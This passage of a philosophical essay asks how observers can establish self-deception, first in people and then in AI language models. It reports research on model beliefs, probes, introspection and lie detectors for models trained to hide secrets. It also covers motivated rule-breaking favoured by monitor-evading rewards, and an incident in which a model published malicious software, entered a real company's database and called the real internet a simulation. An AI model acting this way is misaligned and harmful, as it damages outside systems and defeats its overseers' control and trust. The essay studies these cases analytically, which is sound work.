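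Johnson reports that children first learn that they and other people can have false beliefs, then that people are to blame for deceiving others, and finally, at about eight or nine, that self-deceivers can be to blame for their own false beliefs. This suggests that blame is part of how people ordinarily think about self-deception, but it doesn't show that self-deceivers deserve blame.

Galeotti's *The Attribution of Responsibility to Self-Deceivers* describes a dispute about whether self-deceivers are responsible for their self-deception. Neil Levy argues that if desires simply cause biased beliefs, as on Mele's account, then self-deceivers lack the control that responsibility requires. They might have a duty to examine their beliefs when the subject is morally important or when they have doubts, but they may not realize that the subject is important, and on Mele's account they may have no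 doubts.

Mele thinks that people can control their desires and emotions before these distort their thinking. Galeotti objects that there is nothing wrong with wanting one's partner to be faithful, and that people do not control how such a wish affects their thinking. Dana Nelkin compares self-deception to inattention, for which we hold people responsible although they do not directly control it either. Galeotti thinks that responsibility does not require control, that self-deception is something the person does, and that he can respond to reasons afterward, when others ask him to justify himself.

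Nelkin's comparison seems persuasive for the landlord, who could have had the boiler inspected however he felt about it. It is less persuasive for Beth, a twelve-year-old who has just lost her father and prefers to look at happy photographs. Wehofsits also defends responsibility and points out that people can sometimes control the later stages of a process that began automatically. In one set of tests, people committed to responding without prejudice showed less automatic racial bias than others. But this does not show that the commitment reduced their bias, since less biased people may find such a commitment easier to make.

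None of Mele's four conditions mentions blame, so an observer could establish that Beth meets all of them and still think she did nothing wrong. Johnson may be right that people usually blame those they call self-deceived, but to blame someone fairly, an observer has to show something more, such as that the person could reasonably have been expected to do better.

### Who should judge?

In *Detecting Deception*, the psychologist Kenneth Gergen (1997) objects to Mele's account on political grounds. He argues that the term "self-deception" has traditionally served to disqualify what people say about themselves, and that Mele's definition does not change this. He also argues that the definition makes scientists the judges, because it suggests that scientific practice is how people get rid of bias. He asks how, on Mele's definition, we could rule out that Mele is self-deceived in his conclusions.

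Rorty worries about the "hidden politics" of attributing self-deception. We call single-minded loyalty self-deception when we dislike it, but courage or purposeful resolution when we admire it. People who do not react as we would like become easy targets for the charge. An observer therefore has good reason to ask whether he would say the same about someone on his own side.

Mele's answer to Gergen mainly addresses a different complaint, that studies of biased thinking are not about self-deception in the ordinary sense. It relies on his view that people recognize self-deception better than they explain it, which is unlikely to reassure someone who worries about the authority of experts. But Mele also says that when psychoanalysts offer evidence for their theories, he and others can assess it. Similarly, a psychologist who calls Sam self-deceived has to give reasons, and Sam and his friends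 can dispute them.

The judges don't have to be scientists, either. Galeotti argues that friends and relatives can often detect self-deception because they don't share the person's anxious wish that p. The political theorist Alfred Moore objects that even dispassionate people always rely on value judgments when they assess evidence. Galeotti replies that observers only need to be free of that particular wish, not of all values and emotions. This seems enough to make them useful, but they can still be biased. A friend who hopes that Sam's marriage will fail doesn't share Sam's wish, but is a poor judge because of that hope.

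Gergen's charge applies more strongly to accounts that require a hidden belief, because an observer who uses them has to overrule Sam about what he believes. On Mele's account, the friend rejects only Sam's view of Sally and, usually, Sam's explanation of why he holds it. That is still a serious criticism of Sam, but he remains the best source on much of what the friend needs to know, including what Sally has told him about Jones.

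Sam's denial that he is deceiving himself cannot make it more likely that he is, because people who are not self-deceived say the same thing at least as often as people who are. If the friend replies that self-deceivers always say that, and counts the denial as further evidence, he leaves Sam with no way to clear himself.

### How much evidence is enough?

The stakes affect whether an observer should voice an attribution, but not how strongly the evidence supports it. If the friend's evidence makes it 0.73 likely that Sam is self-deceived, that probability is the same whether the friend mentions it to his wife or says it in a divorce court. If wrongly calling Sam self-deceived is as bad as wrongly keeping quiet, the friend should speak when the probability is above 0.5. If it is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75, and if it is nine times as bad, to 0.9. At 0.73, he should speak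 only in the first case.

Higher stakes call for stronger evidence when the main danger is a false accusation, but sometimes silence is more dangerous. If Dr. Androvna's friends say nothing until they are nearly certain that she is deceiving herself, she may lose her chance of treatment. Galeotti imagines a government that deceives itself into believing that a terrorist group is about to launch a nuclear attack, then attacks the country it thinks is harboring the group. An adviser who suspected the self-deception before the attack should be able to ask for an independent review of the evidence without meeting the standard of proof that a court should have to meet to punish the leaders afterward.

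Observers can also adjust how much evidence they require to suit themselves, much as Helen did when she judged her husband. Sam's brother-in-law, who has never liked him, may lose nothing by wrongly calling him self-deceived, and so may do it on very little evidence. He ought to consider the harm to Sam as well.

An observer can often avoid the worst of these harms by leaving the attribution unspoken. Androvna's friends can tell her that her symptoms look serious and that she should have them examined, without saying why they think she has put it off. This may get her to a doctor even if she has been deceiving herself. If she has already seen one and kept the result private, her friends will not have wrongly accused her of self-deception.

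## What an AI system's statements show about its beliefs

All of Mele's conditions presuppose that the subject believes p. Sam's friends may wonder whether he really believes that Sally is faithful, but they don't doubt that he has beliefs. To find out whether an AI system is self-deceived, an observer has to determine both whether it has beliefs at all and whether it believes p, because a system can output a false sentence without believing it, and perhaps without believing anything. A system's reported belief is what its output states as true, whether or not the system believes it.

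Most of the research concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that a model turns each token of the user's text into a list of numbers and revises these lists in a long series of steps called layers, which also pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. The last layer gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

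Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. They then fine-tune it, for example by having people rate its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Neither stage rewards truth directly, though true answers often do well in both. Many recent models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

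### Rival readings of a false answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a model answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra." The model may believe this, perhaps because many people made the same mistake in its training text.

But the answer may also be an accident. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, and the program picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, about one user in ten will get the wrong city. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) warns against treating such an output as what the model preferred. Even if "Sydney" has the higher probability, this may only reflect how often people write about Sydney and Australia together.

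Or the user may have asked the model to play a quiz contestant who is bad at geography. Shkolnikov compares this kind of case to a person reading aloud a misleading script that someone else wrote.

Developers may also have trained the model to give this answer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model might come to believe this, or it might only learn the response as a conditioned reflex. If it still believes that the sky is another color, it is lying by the study's definition, which counts any false statement that the speaker believes to be false as a lie.

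Shkolnikov gives an example of how an output can mislead when considered alone. A program flips one coin to choose between "I will trade on insider information" and "I will not," and another to choose between "I will admit this" and "I will not." A quarter of the time, the two statements together describe a plan to trade illegally and hide it. The program produces that combination by chance, not because it would mislead anyone.

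In this case, a model could meet Mele's conditions only if it believes Sydney is the capital. Audi's account would not make the observer's task much easier, since it still requires a sincere avowal and an unconscious belief in the truth.

### What would count as a belief

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it fundamentally just predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favored people for reproducing rather than for believing truths, yet people track the truth about many things because it is useful. Tracking the truth could also help a model predict text. This shows that a model could have beliefs, but not that any model does.

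Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for them in the activations. An observer can learn which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering him a dollar if one is true or a dollar if the other is, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. They give four standards for counting something inside a model as a belief:

1. Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
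2. Coherence: if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
3. Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher could alter the model's activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, it was probably using the representation.

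All four standards come in degrees. The accuracy standard is a problem for anyone looking for self-deception, because a self-deceived system must believe something false. Herrmann and Levinstein expect researchers to develop a method on true beliefs and then extend it to false ones. But researchers can check the method only on settled facts, and people most want to know what a model believes about disputed questions.

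Other philosophers look to behavior. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods of finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile and need a basis in behavior. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the cautious working hypothesis that models sometimes have beliefs in a lean sense. Such beliefs are defined by what they do and may lack the experience that accompanies human belief. If this hypothesis is right, an observer can ask what a model believes without first deciding whether it is conscious.

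Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to models mean it literally, and that models may plausibly have such states, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have degrees of confidence, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. Researchers usually ask the model how confident it is, ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, or read off the probability the model assigns to a token such as "True."

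Answer frequencies are hard to interpret as confidence partly because they depend on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. For two possible answers, the program raises the odds to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.75 at a temperature of 1, or odds of 3 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, and at a temperature of 2 they fall to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 0.63. Changing the temperature surely doesn't change what the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest that researchers could use the temperature from training, usually 1, but they point out that nobody has explained why the frequencies would then match the model's confidence.

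### Whether reported beliefs stay the same

Repeated questions can at least help rule out accidents. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They answered 16 prompts about each case, judging how likely something was in three and making a decision in the other 13, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

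Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from a model's answers to some of the prompts, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions usually ranked a pair of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probability that one of the best models gave when asked directly was over 90 percent as predictive as all its other answers. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, they often needed a higher probability to take an action if the prompt described it as a bet.

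Consistency across related questions is good evidence that a capable model's answers are not accidental. On the interpretationist view, it is also evidence of belief. It is less help in distinguishing belief from role-play or lying, because a good actor or a careful liar would also answer consistently. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, uses this consistency to identify a model's belief before counting a contrary statement as a lie. Larger models pass its consistency checks more often. The method works only if the model answers the related questions honestly.

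Smolin and Wilder also asked what holds the belief. They had two models write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which reasoning came before. Two conversations with the same model can therefore produce different reported beliefs, so an observer who opens a new conversation to check what the model believed in an old one may get the wrong answer.

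Models do much worse at keeping a secret choice. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a model ten numbers or ten named things. The model secretly picked one and answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked which target the model had picked. GPT-4o changed its answer on about 43 percent of turns with numbers and 23 percent with named things, and at least once in every game. Yet the model that checked its yes-or-no answers found no contradictions among them.

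Luo and colleagues describe this as a drift in the model's internal beliefs. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no earlier belief to drift. Suppose a game is run many times at a temperature of 0, so that the program always picks the most probable token and every run is identical. In the final turn, the user raises the temperature and asks for the secret number. Some runs may give 7 and others 4, but the model cannot have chosen different numbers beforehand, because everything up to the last answer was the same. The question also changes the text the model is working from, so even an answer at a temperature of 0 need not reveal an earlier choice.

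The objection seems right, and it makes the result more troubling for anyone who relies on models' self-reports. A person who says "I have picked a number" usually has one in mind. A model may produce the same sentence, answer 20 questions sensibly, and then name a number it had not picked beforehand.

### What a probe can establish

If researchers can't tell what a model believes from its answers, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's activations. For example, they might run the model on a thousand true and false sentences, record its activations after each one, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain something that correlates with whether a sentence is true.

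A probe trained to distinguish true sentences from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would achieve. They point out that a probe might be detecting what most Westerners believe, or what is true and easy to verify online. Keeling and Street add that it might detect a desire, if the model's desires correlated with the truth.

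A probe that finds information in a model's activations does not by itself show that the model uses that information. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this by swapping what seemed to be the representations of truth and falsity while a model judged whether sentences were true. If the model's judgments become systematically less accurate after such a change, it was probably relying on those representations.

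Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They found that large models did well on accuracy, and that changing activations along the directions identified by their probes reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Probes worked consistently across subjects if their training data were diverse. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. These results are better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because they include a test of whether the models use what the probes detect. But they support the general claim that models have beliefs more strongly than any particular claim about what a model believes, especially on subjects where nobody can check the probe.

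Mele's two doubts about the skin responses in Gur and Sackeim's voice experiment also apply to a probe's reading, which might show something less than a belief, or a different belief. But researchers who study models have an advantage, because they can rerun a model on exactly the same text with one thing changed inside it. Gur and Sackeim could not remove a student's supposed belief and see whether he behaved differently.

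### Verifying a belief before testing for lies

People who build lie detectors for models also have to know what a model believes, since otherwise they can't tell whether the detector is right. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The team therefore trained 13 models of its own. One of these treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it writes in its chain of thought that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then answers that it has no information.

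The chain of thought might be a trained response, because the researchers had trained the model on such reasoning. So they also gave it tasks unlike those in its training, where the belief would matter without anyone asking about it. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, the model used the feminine *contente*. Across such tasks, the models with a secret about gender showed the intended belief in 60 percent of cases when built on one base model and 78 percent when built on a newer one. Using the feminine form unprompted is stronger evidence than a direct answer because it shows that the model uses the information in a task that doesn't ask for it.

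Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors. Each detector's score was the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, so chance is 0.5. When a prompt had told the original models to lie, the three detectors that did not read the chain of thought had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models with trained secrets, their median scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth detector, a model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

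They acknowledge that this is circular, since verifying a hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection. The method can establish only beliefs that show up somewhere, and a model might have others that don't. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a probe that finds nothing may have missed a belief, or the model may not have held one when it gave that answer.

Even a long chain of thought may not reveal what a model will decide. In *Think Before You Lie*, a Google DeepMind study, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between honesty and deception in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. Another model then predicted each choice from the reasoning, with any statement of the decision cut off. It correctly predicted 97 percent of the honest choices but only 53 percent of the deceptive ones. Deceptive choices were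 also much more likely to change when the researchers reworded the dilemma. Instability might therefore be a sign of dishonesty, but the models were choosing whether to deceive, not making statements they believed to be false.

### Reports about the model's own mind

To check a model's description of its own state, an observer has to know something about that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) met this requirement by creating the state. Lindsey found the pattern of activations associated with a word such as "dust," added it to a model's activations, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

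At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Injecting concepts did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey's results are good evidence that some reports depend on the model's internal state. But the model failed on most trials. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

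Even a correct report can contain a lot that nobody has verified. One answer described "dust" as feeling artificially prominent, and Lindsey thinks such details may be invented. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that other models could often detect that something was odd but could not reliably identify it, and wrongly guessed common, concrete words such as "apple." They resemble a person who correctly senses that something is wrong and then makes up a reason.

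In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the models monitor their own states at all. They added trials in which the user's text pushed the model toward a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four models often mistook these trials for injections, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two. Their reports may therefore indicate only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well, so the models did not need to use information about their internal states.

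A model's statements about itself may draw on information that an outsider lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that introspection must give more reliable information about a system's internal states than any method someone else could use with the same amount of computation. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a looser definition that does not require this advantage, known as privileged access, or direct access to the internal states. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether models have privileged access. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they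 matched those of other models.

A model may also have information about its state that it doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, though its activations showed clear signs that it had detected one. These signs faded in the last layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it reported injected concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with only a 0.6 percent increase in false alarms, so its original denials were not good evidence that it had detected nothing.

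### An injected pain state

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, studied a state closer to the ones people care about. Other researchers had found a direction in models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Ferrara added this direction to a model's activations during a neutral task, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Odd wording in the model's answer could by itself lead the model to report a change, so Ferrara also showed it the same answer without adding the direction and compared the two reports.

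The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials. The smaller models named pain, sadness or fear hardly any more often than they could from the altered text alone. Keeping the direction active while the models answered made little difference. But a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, and the direction affected what the models did. When the largest model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials under the pain direction and 16 to 29 percent under the sadness direction.

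This looks like the voice experiment with better evidence, because the hidden state changes behavior as well as a measurement. It still doesn't show that the model believes it is in pain. A hungry man may snap at his family without believing he is hungry. The label "pain" may also be wrong. When Ferrara had one model complete sentences beginning "I feel," the direction produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but no words for physical pain. Critics of the original work argue that the direction represents pain as a topic rather than anything about the model itself.

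Still, the answer that nothing had changed was false, and Ferrara could know this because Ferrara had made the change. An observer can therefore sometimes establish that a model's report about its own activations is false. This does not show that the report expressed a belief, or that another statement, such as "I am not suffering", would also be false.

### Claims about consciousness

A model that claims to be conscious has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who are conscious and say so. Keeling and Street point out that the model could therefore report inner states by imitating human language, whether or not it had them. The same objection applies to denials if developers have trained the model to deny having feelings. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it would change when the state it describes changed. A model that correctly calls itself a language model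 because its developers taught it to has not learned this by introspection.

Suppose, using invented figures, that without training on what to say about consciousness, a conscious model would claim to be conscious 80 percent of the time and a model that isn't conscious would do so 60 percent of the time. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the model is conscious, a claim of consciousness would raise that to about 57 percent, and a denial would lower it to about 33 percent. If developers then train the model to deny consciousness 99 percent of the time whether or not it is conscious, a denial leaves the observer at 50 percent. Training a model always to claim consciousness would make its claims equally uninformative.

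Undoing a model's training to deny feelings does not necessarily make its answers reliable. Ferrara also tested models after a modification intended to do this. One model changed its answers, mostly to a single unemotional response, but did so with or without altered activations. The modified models still did not report the pain state.

Training can also make reports more informative if the right answer depends on the model's state. Ferrara trained two of the smaller models to name the injected direction, and they were right on every task held back for testing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another study in which training enabled models to detect up to 95.5 percent of injections with no false alarms. In both cases, the researchers knew what they had injected, so they could mark each answer right or wrong.

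Nobody can mark a model's answers about its own consciousness in this way. There is no agreed theory of which physical or computational states are conscious, and a model's conversation is poor evidence because it learned to talk from people. Haldane's onlookers knew what a lack of oxygen does to people, but observers have no comparable knowledge for judging that a model's claim to be conscious, or its denial, is false. So nobody can yet be confident that either report meets Mele's falsity condition, even if the model believes what it reports.

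## Testing an AI system's false belief against the conditions

Suppose an AI system believes what it reports. An observer must still establish Mele's conditions to call it self-deceived, but has better tools than Sam's friend had. Developers can record all the text a model receives, and testers who set a problem often know the answer. They can also do a replay, running the model again from some point in the record with one thing changed. Sam's friend would have learned a great deal if it had been possible to replay the past month with a Sam who didn't care whether Sally was faithful.

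These tools make it easier to establish that a belief is false and to identify what evidence the subject had. They don't show whether a language model has motives, or whether the reasoning it writes produces its answers.

### Answers that follow a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) compared three small language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The questions covered algebra, science, general knowledge and common sense. The hint was a sentence saying that an expert favored one option, a conversation that showed the model as having already chosen it, or a tag marking it as correct. They call a response motivated if the model switches to the hinted option, resistant if it keeps its original answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway.

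Kunda could show that a wish had probably affected a group of women, but not which women it had affected. Mirtaheri and Belkin can classify each response separately because the same model answers the same question twice. The model always picked the most probable token, so changes between its two answers were not due to chance.

But a model can follow a hint without having a motive to believe it. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.4, option A 0.3, and two others 0.15 each. It then learns that an expert who is right 80 percent of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, has chosen A. The probability of A rises to about 84 percent, so the model should switch even if it has no wishes. If its written reasoning then defends A without mentioning the expert, the reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer, but the answer itself may be a sensible use of the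 evidence.

The hint that shows the model as having already answered comes closest to supplying a motive, since people often want to defend what they have said. It also produced the most switches. However, the user then asked the model to explain its reasoning, and the model may have taken this as a request to defend the answer already given. A "motivated" answer need not be false either. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option in turn, including the correct one, so a switch from a wrong answer to the right one also counts as motivated.

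The models followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra. This resembles the finding that people deceive themselves more easily when their information is vague. But someone who sensibly takes more advice on questions they can't work out for themselves would show the same pattern.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then set aside responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint and trained probes on the models' activations. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict, to some extent, whether its response would be motivated. Given one motivated response and one other response, both chosen at random, a probe scored the motivated one higher 65 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes applied after the reasoning distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones better than GPT-5-nano did, a small model that read the whole chain of thought.

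The early predictions raise a problem for the causal condition. If a model settles on its answer before it starts to reason, then biased reasoning can't have produced the answer, just as favorable reviews a man reads after buying a car can't explain why he bought it. But the probes don't show that the answer was settled. They might only be detecting that the model found a question hard, and that difficulty would make the model more likely to change its answer later. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes rely on and whether those features cause the switching.

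They also trained probes to identify the hinted option from the model's activations. For one model and one kind of hint, the probes' accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle, and rose to 95 percent at the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could often identify the hint even when the model didn't follow it, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that it caused the answer.

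Researchers could test the role of the written reasoning more directly by replacing the middle of it with a good argument for another option and having the model continue from there. If the model still gave the hinted option, that part of the text probably wasn't producing the answer. Even then, biased processing of the evidence might have occurred in the activations without appearing in the text, just as Sid doesn't write down his reasons for thinking that Roz loves him.

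### Whether a trained tendency is a motive

A closer test of motivation would keep the evidence the same and change what the model tends to pursue. In *The ends justify the thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used rewards to train tendencies into models, then gave them instructions that conflicted with those tendencies. The models wrote plausible justifications for breaking the instructions and played down the possible harm. Most of the strongest reasoning models could detect this when reading the text, but smaller ones missed some of it and were occasionally persuaded by the justifications.

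This is better evidence of a directional bias than the hint experiments are, because the researchers knew what the training had rewarded. It is less useful for the falsity condition, because a model that argues that an instruction doesn't apply may be interpreting the instruction too generously, and may not be wrong about any plain fact.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can favor motivated reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The monitor catches one violation in five. If the model keeps the rule, it completes the task 30 percent of the time and earns 3 points on average. If it breaks the rule, it completes the task 90 percent of the time and earns 9 points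 less an average penalty of 4, or 5 points, so training will favor breaking the rule. If the model is more likely to break the rule after writing that it doesn't really apply, training may also make that kind of reasoning more common. Because Baum's argument concerns incentives, it does not show that training has produced such reasoning in a particular model.

It also leaves open whether the result is a motive. Natural selection gave people both a fear of heights and a blink reflex, but only the fear is a motive in Mele's sense. Shkolnikov distinguishes objectives that a prompt or training supplies from those that originate in the model, but Mele's conditions don't depend on this distinction. Sam, for example, would still be self-deceived if his parents had taught him to want a lasting marriage.

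How the tendency affects belief matters more. Suppose a model keeps concluding that it is in a simulation. This may be a habit formed because most of its training took place in simulations, or the model may be pursuing a task that it could acceptably finish only in a simulation. Only the second explanation would clearly involve a motivational bias. An experimenter could separate the two by reversing the stakes, giving the model a task that it may finish only if the systems are real. The habit would still lead it to say "simulation," but a motive to finish would push it toward "real."

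### A model that took the internet for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests. In these tests, a model has to find a secret piece of information on a fictional organization's computers. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

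In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then entered a security company's database. Throughout the run of almost 1,900 actions, the model generally described the internet it had reached as simulated in its chain of thought. Let p be the proposition that this internet was a simulation.

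The falsity condition is easy to establish, because real machines installed the package. But during the test, the testers also thought the model had no connection to the real internet, so an observer who asked them then whether p was false would probably have got the wrong answer. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents later by searching about 141,000 test records, and that search missed the fourth.

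Replays also make it harder to test this condition, because a safe replay is itself a simulation. When Anthropic later recreated this kind of exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. In all of these, it treated either the whole environment or the people and bots in it as fake. This belief was true, so the model couldn't be self-deceived in holding it, just as Sam isn't self-deceived if Sally and Jones are only planning a party. A replay can show how a model handles evidence, but the false belief has to come from the original incident.

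The warrant condition depends on what evidence the model had. The record of that evidence is much better than anything available about Sam, since it contains every result the model received. But the model didn't have access to all of these results throughout the run. A long run exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, so the system periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. The model then loses access to anything the summary leaves out, unless it can look it up again. Shortly before the second summary, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged, when asked, that it might be affecting real systems. Immediately afterward, it did so about 40 percent of the time.

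It is less clear whether what a model learned in training counts as its evidence. To recognize a genuine security certificate, Mythos 5 had to draw on facts that appear nowhere in the record. If it could produce them when asked, they resemble Beth's memories of her father, which count as her evidence even when she isn't thinking about them. But a model may be unable to use a fact it encountered in training, as a person may be unable to recall something he once read. An observer therefore can't tell from the training text alone which facts the model still had.

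Anthropic addressed part of this problem by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation and asking whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results pointed to a real system. The model in the incident clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 percent and ignored the question in the other 27 percent.

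The comparison shows that the model could recognize the signs. Even when the model took a position, it described the evidence as real less than 2 percent of the time, so inattention to the question doesn't explain the gap. But the copies lacked the context, and some of that context was legitimate evidence for p. The exercise involved a fictional company, and testers do build imitation websites. Similarly, a person who should think a policeman in the street is real has reason to doubt it when the same policeman is on a film set.

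The signs are also hard to add up because they may not be independent. Suppose that tests with a convincing replica of the internet are 100 times as common as tests connected to the real one by mistake. If the model then receives ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as on a replica, the probability that the internet is real rises to about 91 percent. But if a replica good enough to produce one of these signs would produce all ten, they count as only one sign, and the probability is about 2 percent. An observer therefore can't tell what the evidence supported from the share of results that look real alone.

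Other models provide something like Mele's impartial panel. Anthropic gave them the record up to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and asked them whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1, a later model, acknowledged this most often, about 65 percent of the time, and some of the others rarely did. The evidence at that stage may therefore have been fairly evenly balanced. Later, Mythos 5 took the outside systems that installed its package for scripted actors in the exercise. By then, p could be true only if testers had copied much of the internet and filled it with convincing strangers, which seems far less likely than a mistake in a network setting. The warrant condition was probably met for much of the run, though perhaps not at the start. In this respect, Mythos 5 resembles Sam, who had good reason for his belief at first but was wrong to keep it.

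### From misreading to motive

The bias condition requires a motive that distorted how the model treated the evidence, and the timing suggests one. Anthropic stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed itself to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88 percent of its answers, but by the 250th action the figure had dropped to about 15 percent. The evidence that the internet was real had not weakened. The model may have read it differently because it now had a plan to protect.

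Another explanation is that models tend to continue whatever they have been doing. In one set of replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that this momentum contributed to the biased reading of the evidence. A model could continue this way without any desire to finish.

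Anthropic also notes that its models may lean toward "simulation" when uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulated. This is the unmotivated habit described above, and nobody reports having reversed the stakes to rule it out.

A training comparison gives better evidence of a motive to finish. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more exercises that teach appropriate boundaries. In some of these, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Another model then scored biased reasoning in 12 kinds of test scenario, from 1 for the best behavior to 10 for the worst. The median score was 6 for the midway version, 4 for the final Mythos 5, and 2 for the version with the extra exercises. If learning to give up makes a model read its evidence more fairly, a drive to finish probably contributed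 to its bias. But the exercises may also have taught other things, such as general caution about what is real.

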